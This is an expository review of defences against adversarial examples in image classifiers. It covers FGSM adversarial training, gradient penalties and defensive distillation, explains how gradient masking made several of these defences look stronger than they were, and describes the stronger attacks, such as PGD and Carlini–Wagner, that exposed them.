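# Gradient smoothing and FGSM adversarial training as defences against adversarial examples

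## Adversarial examples, input gradients and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed each pixel in a photograph of a panda by roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, then labelled the panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

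Researchers have since proposed many defences, most of which failed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers quickly showed most published defences had been tested incorrectly or incompletely. Gradient smoothing and FGSM adversarial training both have a long record of such flawed tests. Gradient smoothing trains a network so that its error changes less around the training images. FGSM adversarial training trains it on images altered by a single, fast attack step. Both act on the gradient of the network's error with respect to its input. Most attacks follow this gradient, so a defence can look strong merely because it has made the gradient useless to an attacker.

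### The classifier and its loss

An image classifier receives an image x as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, Z(x), and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

Fᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x))

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability. During training, the cross-entropy loss measures how badly the network did on an image x whose correct class is y. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to y, so it is near 0 for a confident correct answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. This loss is written L(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's weights.

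Training uses backpropagation to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Backpropagation also gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Together, these pixel derivatives form the input gradient, ∇ₓL. An attacker who holds the weights fixed can use it to decide which pixels to brighten or darken to increase the loss.

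Most of the experiments use three public image collections. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32 colour images in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

### The perturbation budget

Carlini and colleagues call x′ an adversarial example for x if the classifier gets x′ wrong and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Some definitions also require the classifier to get x right. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

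The two most important measures of distance here are the L∞ and L2 norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move every pixel value at once by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it lets an attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels. Budgets in the two norms therefore allow different changes. Moving all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, but an L2 budget of 1.74 would also allow an attacker to turn one black pixel fully white. A claim of robustness is hard to interpret unless it states both the norm and the budget.

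Neither norm matches human vision well. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible but produces a large L2 distance. They also doubt the whole scenario, since an intruder who can edit pixels inside a company's data stream might as well edit the prediction. Carlini and colleagues concede that these budgets describe real threats poorly, but argue for keeping them because a model that fails under such a tight, well-defined limit will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic ones. That seems a fair reason to use the norms as a test, though passing it doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand attacks such as stickers on road signs.

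### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the network and its weights and can therefore compute the input gradient, while a black-box attacker sees only the outputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that earlier papers had used these labels for several slightly different situations, so readers may need to check how each paper defines them.

A black-box attacker, who has no access to a network's internals, can still attack it. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning an image built to fool one network also fools another, so the attacker can train a substitute network and attack that instead. The attacker can also estimate the gradient by slightly changing one input value at a time and observing the output, but this is slow. Mucsányi and colleagues count 120,001 queries for a single colour image of 200 by 200 pixels.

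An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and designs the attack around it. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive, because a tester can know every weight and still run a standard attack with its default settings. Carlini and colleagues think such tests have very little value. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design.

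### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues follows from treating the loss as a straight line near the image. Write g for the input gradient and δ for the change to the image. For a small δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker wants the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Under an L∞ limit the coordinates do not compete for a shared allowance, so the attacker can maximise each term by itself: δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive, and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. Hence

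x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

followed by clipping, so that all values stay between 0 and 1. To first order the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values |gᵢ|. The size of each gᵢ has dropped out of the step, and a pixel that barely matters moves as far as one that matters a lot. (Under an L2 limit the coordinates do share an allowance, and the best step points along g itself.)

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 100 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. An image scores 2, so the output is "yes". An attacker who can change each input by up to ε = 0.25 moves every input by 0.25 against the sign of its weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, so all 100 together lower it by 2.5. The score is now −0.5 and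 the output is "no".

Random changes of the same size would have had much less effect. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by 0.25, a tenth of the attacker's shift. The attacker's effect also grows with the number of inputs. With 10,000 weights of size 0.1 and the same score of 2, a budget of 0.0025 is enough to produce the same shift of 2.5. Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples. They argued that many inputs and roughly linear behaviour are enough to make a model vulnerable, without any unusual nonlinearity, and that designers make neural networks behave fairly linearly because this makes them easier to train.

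For a linear classifier, FGSM gives the worst possible change within the budget. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s in MNIST with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. Deep networks are nonlinear, so the linear approximation holds only near the original image, and FGSM can overshoot or miss. Even so, in 2014 it made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of altered MNIST digits at the same budget. FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is fast enough to use during training, and the paper that introduced it also proposed using it this way.

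### Many steps: PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) copes with the bending by taking small steps and computing the gradient afresh after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. The attack starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

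where α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. On CIFAR-10 they allowed a change of 8 out of 255, and their strongest PGD test took 20 steps of size 2. They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack which uses only gradients would do much better than PGD. The evidence comes from networks whose gradients were informative, and it does not carry over to a defence that spoils them.

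Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Instead of raising the loss as far as a fixed budget allows, their L2 attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t. It searches over an unrestricted variable w, sets x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) so that every pixel value automatically lies between 0 and 1, and minimises

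‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The first term is the squared distance from the original. The second is the gap between the largest other logit and the target's logit, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ. With κ = 0, the target only needs the largest logit, while a larger κ requires a more confident misclassification. A repeated search finds the smallest constant c that works. The method needs far more computation than FGSM, which takes one step. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of their method, they ran 20 rounds of the search with 10,000 descent steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image.

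The choice of logits over probabilities mattered later. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. For one version that used the softmax output, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. An attack that relies on such a gradient therefore has almost no signal at its starting point.

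### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a specified attack at a specified budget. Ideally, we would measure the share for which no change within the budget causes a mistake. An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that the image is vulnerable, but an attack can also miss one that exists. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it.

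Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With the same weights and perturbation budget, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The network was a sound defence by the standards of 2017, but testing it with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by ten points compared with 20-step PGD.

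Weak tests can be far more misleading than that. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, with FGSM as the only attack. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the ten classes apart.

Several attacks together give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy if an image counts as robust only when it survives all of them. For example, if two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, robust accuracy is 50% against either attack alone but 0% against both. AutoAttack, a later standard, combines four attacks in this way, and its result is also an upper bound. Checking every possible perturbation is infeasible, because a budget of 8 steps either way allows up to 17 values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10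 image, or up to 17 to the power 3,072 candidates. Mathematical proofs can supply a lower bound, but when Carlini and colleagues reviewed them in 2019, they mostly required specially designed networks and certified only small budgets.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a state in which the input gradient no longer leads to adversarial examples, although they exist within the budget. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a kind of defence mechanism. It is safer to think of it as a condition of the network, because training can produce it unintentionally.

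The 100-input classifier above shows how easily this happens. Multiplying all its weights by 100 doesn't change its answer on any image, since every score keeps its sign, but the score of 2 becomes 200. For a two-class classifier of this kind, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss then contains a factor of about e⁻²⁰⁰, roughly 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the single-precision numbers that neural networks commonly use, so the computer stores zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged, and PGD fails too. By these two tests the new classifier withstands an attack that broke the old one, yet moving each input by 0.25 against its weight still flips the answer. An adaptive attacker would notice the zeros, take the gradient of the score instead of the loss, and succeed in one step.

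Masking can also leave a gradient that is large but misleading, if the loss is so jagged around the image that its local slope does not give an attacker a useful direction. Masking that flattens the loss is harder to detect in smoothing defences, because they aim to produce small input gradients. The gradient may be small because the network's output changes slowly around the image, in which case an attacker needs a larger change to cause a mistake. But the loss may also be flat while the nearest misclassified image is as close as before, and we cannot distinguish these cases from the size of the gradient alone.

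## 2014–2015: Training on one-step adversarial examples

Training a network on adversarial examples slightly predates FGSM. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) describes an early trial on MNIST. The experimenters kept a pool of adversarial digits, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data. Their small network reached a test error below 1.2%, but the method was too slow for extensive use because each adversarial digit required solving a constrained optimisation problem. FGSM is fast enough because it needs only one gradient per image.

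### The argument from linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to think that an attack that needs so little computation would be good enough. They thought that roughly linear behaviour makes networks vulnerable, whereas the earlier suspicion was that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even sigmoid units, whose response levels off at both ends, work mostly in their nearly straight middle range. If the loss is close to linear around an image, one step along the sign of the gradient should produce most of the increase in loss that any attack of the same size could.

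As evidence for this, they moved an MNIST digit steadily along the FGSM direction and found that the logits changed almost linearly and the digit stayed misclassified over a wide range of step sizes. Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If networks trained on the same data all resemble one linear classifier, they should share its weaknesses. They made adversarial digits for a maxout network and tested them on a plain linear classifier. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier's wrong class matched the maxout network's 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, a much less linear model whose units respond only near particular points, matched it 54.3% of the time.

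Goodfellow and colleagues thought deep networks could be made to resist adversarial examples. A linear classifier cannot keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different outputs. A network with a large enough hidden layer can, but ordinary training does not reward this. The researchers proposed adding such a reward to the training objective.

### The training loop

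The new objective mixes the loss on the clean image with the loss on its FGSM version:

L̃ = α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

They used α = 0.5 throughout, which was their first guess. For each small batch of training images, the procedure is:

1. Run the clean images through the current network and compute the loss and the input gradient.
2. Move every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient, and keep the correct label.
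3. Run the altered images through the same network and compute their loss.
4. Average the two losses and adjust the weights to reduce the average.
5. Make new altered images from the updated network for the next batch.

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, described this as a form of robust optimisation, which looks for the solution with the best worst case:

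min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The inner maximisation can't be solved exactly for a deep network, so they replaced it with one step that changes the input to increase the loss, followed by one step that changes the weights to reduce it. Their version leaves out the loss on clean images and trains only on altered ones. It needs two forward and two backward passes per batch, so they expected training to take twice as long as usual.

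The weight update in step 4 treats the altered image as fixed, although the image depends on the weights. The sign function's derivative is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined, so the gradient does not capture how the attack changes with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tried attacks without this limitation, such as adding a scaled copy of the gradient, but training on the resulting examples improved the network's accuracy much less. They suggested that these examples may be easier to resist.

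### Logistic regression and the L1 penalty

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the true worst case, so we can write down exactly what adversarial training minimises. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score be w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. The ordinary loss is ζ(−m), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). An attacker who moves every input by ε against the correct answer lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ε‖w‖₁. The worst-case loss is therefore

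ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − m)

(The formula printed in the 2014 paper is right only for y = +1.)

This resembles the L1 weight penalty, which minimises ζ(−m) + λ‖w‖₁, but adversarial training puts the norm inside ζ, so its effect fades when the margin is large. For the classifier with 100 weights of size 0.1, ‖w‖₁ = 10, so an attack with a budget of 0.25 lowers every margin by 2.5. This raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.97 for an image with a margin of 2, but only from 0.002 to 0.03 for an image with a margin of 6. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.25 adds 2.5 in both cases, so it continues to shrink the weights even when the classifier is already safe from the attack.

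The adversarial term doesn't fade if the model is too simple to fit the data with a wide margin, and adversarial training then makes the fit worse. With several classes, an L1 penalty overstates the danger further, because it treats each class's score as if the attacker could perturb it separately, when the same change to the image affects all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues found that their maxout networks trained well on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but brought no benefit. *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization* (2018) extends the comparison to generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, and finds that FGSM training, unlike an L1 penalty, automatically scales its penalty to the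 noise level.

### FGSM training as a gradient penalty

For a deep network there is no such exact formula, but the straight-line approximation gives an estimate. An FGSM step raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values in the input gradient, so

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁

With α = 0.5, the mixed objective becomes

L̃ ≈ ½L + ½(L + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁) = L + (ε/2)‖∇ₓL‖₁

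To first order, then, FGSM training is gradient smoothing, because it amounts to training on clean images with a penalty on the L1 norm of the input gradient. In *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) derived the relation for attackers limited in other norms too. An L2 limit, for example, leads to a penalty on the gradient's L2 norm. An explicit penalty requires a second derivative, that of the input gradient with respect to the weights, whereas FGSM training obtains nearly the same weight update from an ordinary gradient at a second point.

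*Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization* (2019) gives the error of the first-order approximation as order ε², so for a smooth loss, halving the budget cuts the error to about a quarter. At larger budgets the error can be substantial, even for logistic regression. For the image with a margin of 2, the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss is 0.42, while the true value is 0.97.

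The discrepancy is extreme in the earlier example of gradient masking, where all the weights are multiplied by 100. The gradient penalty is almost zero, but the attack lowers the margin from 200 to −50, so the true worst-case loss is about 50. FGSM training would penalise this classifier heavily if the computer kept enough precision to determine the signs of the gradient. Otherwise the training loss would also be close to zero.

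In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of the same design with gradient penalties, one-step adversarial examples and 7-step PGD, each at many strengths. The curves for a gradient penalty and the matching one-step attack almost coincided, and all these methods gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability. The tests used PGD, so the results did not depend on a one-step attack. But they allowed pixels to change by only 0.5% of their range. This is about 1.3/255, roughly a sixth of the 8/255 in Mądry and colleagues' tests. The close match is good evidence of equivalence for small changes, but much weaker evidence for larger ones.

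*Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on a result for two-class problems that links adversarial training to a penalty on a nonlocal measure of the decision boundary's length, rather than on the input gradient. The decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's answer changes.

### The MNIST results

Goodfellow and colleagues presented adversarial training largely as a way to reduce errors on ordinary digits. It lowered the error of a maxout network from 0.94% to 0.84%. The network already used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on adversarial validation digits to decide when to stop training. Five runs averaged 0.782% error. The same large network without adversarial training had 1.14% error.

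Their claim about robustness was more modest: the network had become "somewhat resistant". The results with ε = 0.25 were:

| Network tested | Network used to make the FGSM examples | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Itself | 89.4% |
| Adversarially trained | Itself | 17.9% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 19.6% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 40.9% |
| Trained with random changes of +ε or −ε | Itself | 86.2% |
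| Trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε | Itself | 90.4% |

The two networks trained on noise show that varying the training images more was not enough, because random changes rarely produce a difficult example. The adversarially trained network did far better, but its average confidence when it made a mistake was still 81.4%.

Every figure in the table comes from FGSM, the same attack that generated the training data. The 17.9% error therefore means 82.1% robust accuracy under FGSM, but it doesn't show how many other harmful changes exist within the budget. The transfer test adds a little information, because examples made on the ordinary network would still work if training had made the new network's gradient useless to an attacker. Those examples caused 19.6% error, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples made on the new network itself. The gap is small, but an attacker who has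 the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so it suggests that FGSM was missing some adversarial examples.

Goodfellow and colleagues also didn't report how many digits the network got wrong under both attacks, so its robust accuracy, meaning the share of digits it classified correctly under both, could be anywhere from 62.5% to 80.4%. They didn't try an attack with several smaller steps, the kind that later defeated many FGSM-trained networks.

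Other work from 2015 left the same gap. Shaham and colleagues collected 1,203 one-step adversarial digits that an ordinary network got wrong. A network adversarially trained with an L∞ limit classified 79.96% of them correctly, and accuracy on clean digits rose from 99.09% to 99.33%. On CIFAR-10, the trained network classified 65.01% of 1,712 such examples correctly, again with a small gain on clean images. Their new attacks on the trained networks used FGSM. Lyu and colleagues tested robustness only with random Gaussian noise, which is a much weaker test.

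### Later tests of the linear explanation

FGSM can succeed even when the network is not linear all the way from the original image to the adversarial example. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions within which its logits are exactly linear. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one region into another.

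The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many borders between linear pieces. In one comparison of normally trained networks, the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a random direction, although the ratio was 0.99 or less for a quarter of the lines. Because the number of pieces matters little if their slopes are nearly the same, Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error of more than 250%.

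They concluded that their results falsified the core assumption of the linear explanation. The results do rule out its literal form, in which an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece. But FGSM only needs the loss to rise along the step, which can happen even if the gradient changes greatly in other directions. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that a linear approximation closely predicted the logits of robust networks after a small adversarial step, even though the networks were less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones. The networks' robustness probably matters here, since Sotoudeh and Thakur found that training for robustness left up to five times fewer linear pieces along a line.

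That last finding counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' expectation that more nonlinear models would be more resistant. The steepness of the loss seems to explain vulnerability better than its linearity does, because a nearly linear function with a small slope is hard to attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the input gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever training method they used.

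They also corrected Goodfellow and colleagues' prediction that the attacker's effect would grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Typical weights shrink as d grows, so the effect grows only with √d. For example, a layer with 100 inputs might have weights of about 0.1, and one with 10,000 inputs weights of about 0.01. The attacker's effect then rises from 10ε to 100ε, a tenfold increase for a hundredfold increase in inputs. Experiments on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as much as 256 pixels a side agreed with this, but strong PGD training removed the dependence on image size.

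Part of the linear explanation has since been proved, but only for networks with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows that, with high probability, the output of such a network has absolute value at most a, its gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from the input. Following the gradient downhill over that distance then lowers a positive output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, enough to change its sign. Training may break the limit on how much the gradient changes, and the large gradient errors that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured suggest that it often does.

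Evidence from trained networks is mixed. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that removing ReLUs from the later layers of a network made its adversarial examples transfer better, which supports the idea that different networks share a linear component. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that the linear theory does not easily explain why PGD is stronger than FGSM. If the loss were linear throughout the perturbation budget, a single FGSM step would reach its maximum, and PGD's extra steps would gain nothing. Where the gradient changes direction within the budget, FGSM training can lower the loss at the point FGSM reaches and leave a higher loss elsewhere.

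## 2015–2017: Distillation and gradient penalties as smoothing defences

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on altered images, which smooths the loss indirectly. Other researchers at the time tried to smooth the network's output directly, reasoning that if the output changes slowly around an image, a small perturbation shouldn't change the network's answer.

### What smoothness can guarantee

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, give a precise form of this reasoning. Let g(x) be the gap between the logit of the correct class and that of some wrong class, and let K be the steepest slope of g anywhere within a distance R of the image. The gap can fall by at most K per unit of distance, so the wrong class cannot overtake the correct one within a distance of

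min( g(x) / K, R )

For L∞ distances, the slope is the L1 norm of the gradient of g. The 100-input classifier from earlier has a score of 2 and a slope of 10, so no change smaller than 0.2 per input can flip its answer. With the same score and half the slope, a classifier would be safe against changes smaller than 0.4. Multiplying all the weights by 100 gives a score of 200 and a slope of 1,000, so the safe distance is still 0.2.

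The gradient of the loss doesn't separate these cases. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵍ), and its input gradient is

∇ₓL = −p · ∇ₓg

where p = 1/(1 + eᵍ) is the probability of the wrong class. The loss gradient can shrink because ∇ₓg shrinks, which makes the network less sensitive. It can also shrink because p does, which only means that the network has become more confident. A defence that works through p alone merely masks the gradient.

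### An early contractive penalty

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first tried to clean the images with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a clean image from a noisy one. The autoencoder removed much of the adversarial noise. But when they attacked it and the classifier together as one network, they found new adversarial examples with even smaller distortion.

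Gu and Rigazio proposed the Deep Contractive Network, which adds a smoothness penalty to the training loss. The penalty comes from the contractive autoencoder, an earlier type of network whose training discourages strong responses to small input changes. They reported that the penalty made networks more robust without much loss of performance.

The penalty applies to each layer separately. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) objected in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that this limits what the network can learn. It might do so by discouraging harmless combinations of layers. By the chain rule, a layer with a slope of 10 followed by one with a slope of 0.1 has an overall slope of at most 1, but the penalty still discourages the slope of 10.

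### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues tried to make networks smoother by changing the training labels. They adapted distillation, a method for transferring what a large network has learned to a smaller one. The large network, or teacher, labels each training image with the probability it assigns to each class, and the smaller network learns to reproduce these probabilities. These soft labels contain more information than the correct class alone. For example, a badly written 7 might receive 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".

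The method also changes the softmax function by dividing every logit by a constant T, the temperature:

Fᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x)/T)

A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. If two classes have logits 6 apart, they receive 99.75% and 0.25% at T = 1, but about 57% and 43% at T = 20.

Defensive distillation keeps both networks the same size and has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 20.
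2. Run the training images through the teacher at the same temperature and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at T = 20.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues gave two main reasons why this should help. Ordinary labels push the probability of every wrong class towards zero, even for an ambiguous digit, and they thought soft labels would prevent this overconfidence. They also derived how the output probabilities respond to a change in one input value:

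∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ (∂Zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂Zₗ/∂xⱼ)

For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes this derivative smaller. They expected the weights to retain the lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, though they acknowledged that this needed further analysis.

Neither argument for distillation is strong. Papernot et al. acknowledge that an ideal training procedure would make the second network identical to the teacher, so any benefit had to come from imperfect training. Raising the temperature shrinks the derivative only if the logits stay fixed, but training can enlarge them.

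### The reported fall in attack success

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses the network's derivatives to find the most influential pixels and changes a few of them by a large amount. The attack gave up once it had changed more than 112 input values. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to turn each image into all nine wrong classes, which made 900 attempts per network. The attack's success rates were:

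| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Without distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled at T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distilled at T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distilled at T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distilled at T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" reports that distillation at temperature T = 20 reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 89.9% to 16.76%. Ordinary accuracy changed little at this temperature, falling from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rising from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

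They also estimated the smallest share of an image that an attacker would have to change. On MNIST the average rose from 1.55% to 14.08%, which they presented as a large gain in robustness. But they measured it with the same attack, which could change at most 112 pixels, or 14.3% of an MNIST image. Because the average is so close to that limit, it probably reflects where the search stopped rather than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

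When Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on fixed soft labels, with about 0.9 for the correct class and a small equal value for each of the others, JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time. They attributed distillation's advantage to the information in the teacher's labels about which classes resemble each other. The high temperature is at least as good an explanation, because the success rates in the table depend strongly on it.

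### How the gradient disappears

A network trained with its logits divided by T can still become confident by making its logits T times larger. Suppose that after training at T = 20, the correct class's logit exceeds a wrong class's by 6 when both are divided by 20. The original logits then differ by 120, so at T = 1 the wrong class receives a probability of about e⁻¹²⁰, or 10⁻⁵².

The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to zero. With p equal to zero in the two-class formula, the computed gradient of the loss is also zero, however steep the logits are. This effect, called softmax saturation, makes FGSM fail, as it did on the 100-input classifier with enlarged weights. The image is no safer, because the gap and its slope have both grown twentyfold.

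Carlini and Wagner's measurements agree with this account. The absolute values of an image's logits summed to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. This increase of about 83-fold is close to the hundredfold increase that exact compensation would produce.

Papernot and colleagues' results show further signs of saturation. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average size of the attack's gradients was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 test images, and distillation at T = 100 raised that count to 7,908. They interpreted the change as a smoother model, but their software used 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent numbers that small with full precision.

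The network's average confidence on CIFAR-10, counting wrong answers as zero, rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. The T = 20 network classified 81.39% of images correctly, so its average confidence when right was about 99.6%, even though soft labels were supposed to reduce overconfidence.

### How Carlini and Wagner got round it

Papernot and colleagues thought it unclear how an attacker could exploit knowing that a network used distillation. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed one way in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, by repairing the JSMA attack. Papernot and colleagues had run JSMA on the softmax probabilities, whose derivatives vanish in a distilled network. The original version of JSMA used the logits, which do not saturate, but it also fails on distilled networks, for a different reason.

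That version of the attack gives equal weight to a change in any logit, even when the change barely affects the class's probability. For example, a class whose logit rises from −100 to −90 still has a probability of practically zero. The attack may therefore reject a useful pixel because of its effect on a class that the network won't predict. Distillation enlarges all the logits, which makes these irrelevant changes larger too.

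Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before applying the softmax, and used the derivatives of the result. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images and changed about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The result on the distilled network shows that the earlier 0.45% success rate was due more to the weakness of the earlier attack than to the network's robustness. The comparison doesn't show that distillation makes a network weaker, because Carlini and Wagner had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

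In August they went further with the logit-based L2 attack described earlier and two related attacks, one for L∞ distance and one that minimises the number of changed pixels. All three found adversarial examples for every image they tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks distilled at T = 100. Because these attacks have no fixed budget, the size of the change matters as much as the 100% success rate. With a randomly chosen wrong class as the target, the average changes were:

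| Dataset and measure | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels changed | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, L2 distance | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L∞ distance | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels changed | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ distance | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This conclusion is fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ distances nearly doubled. The distilled CIFAR-10 network was still fragile, since its L∞ distance of 0.023 is only about 6/255.

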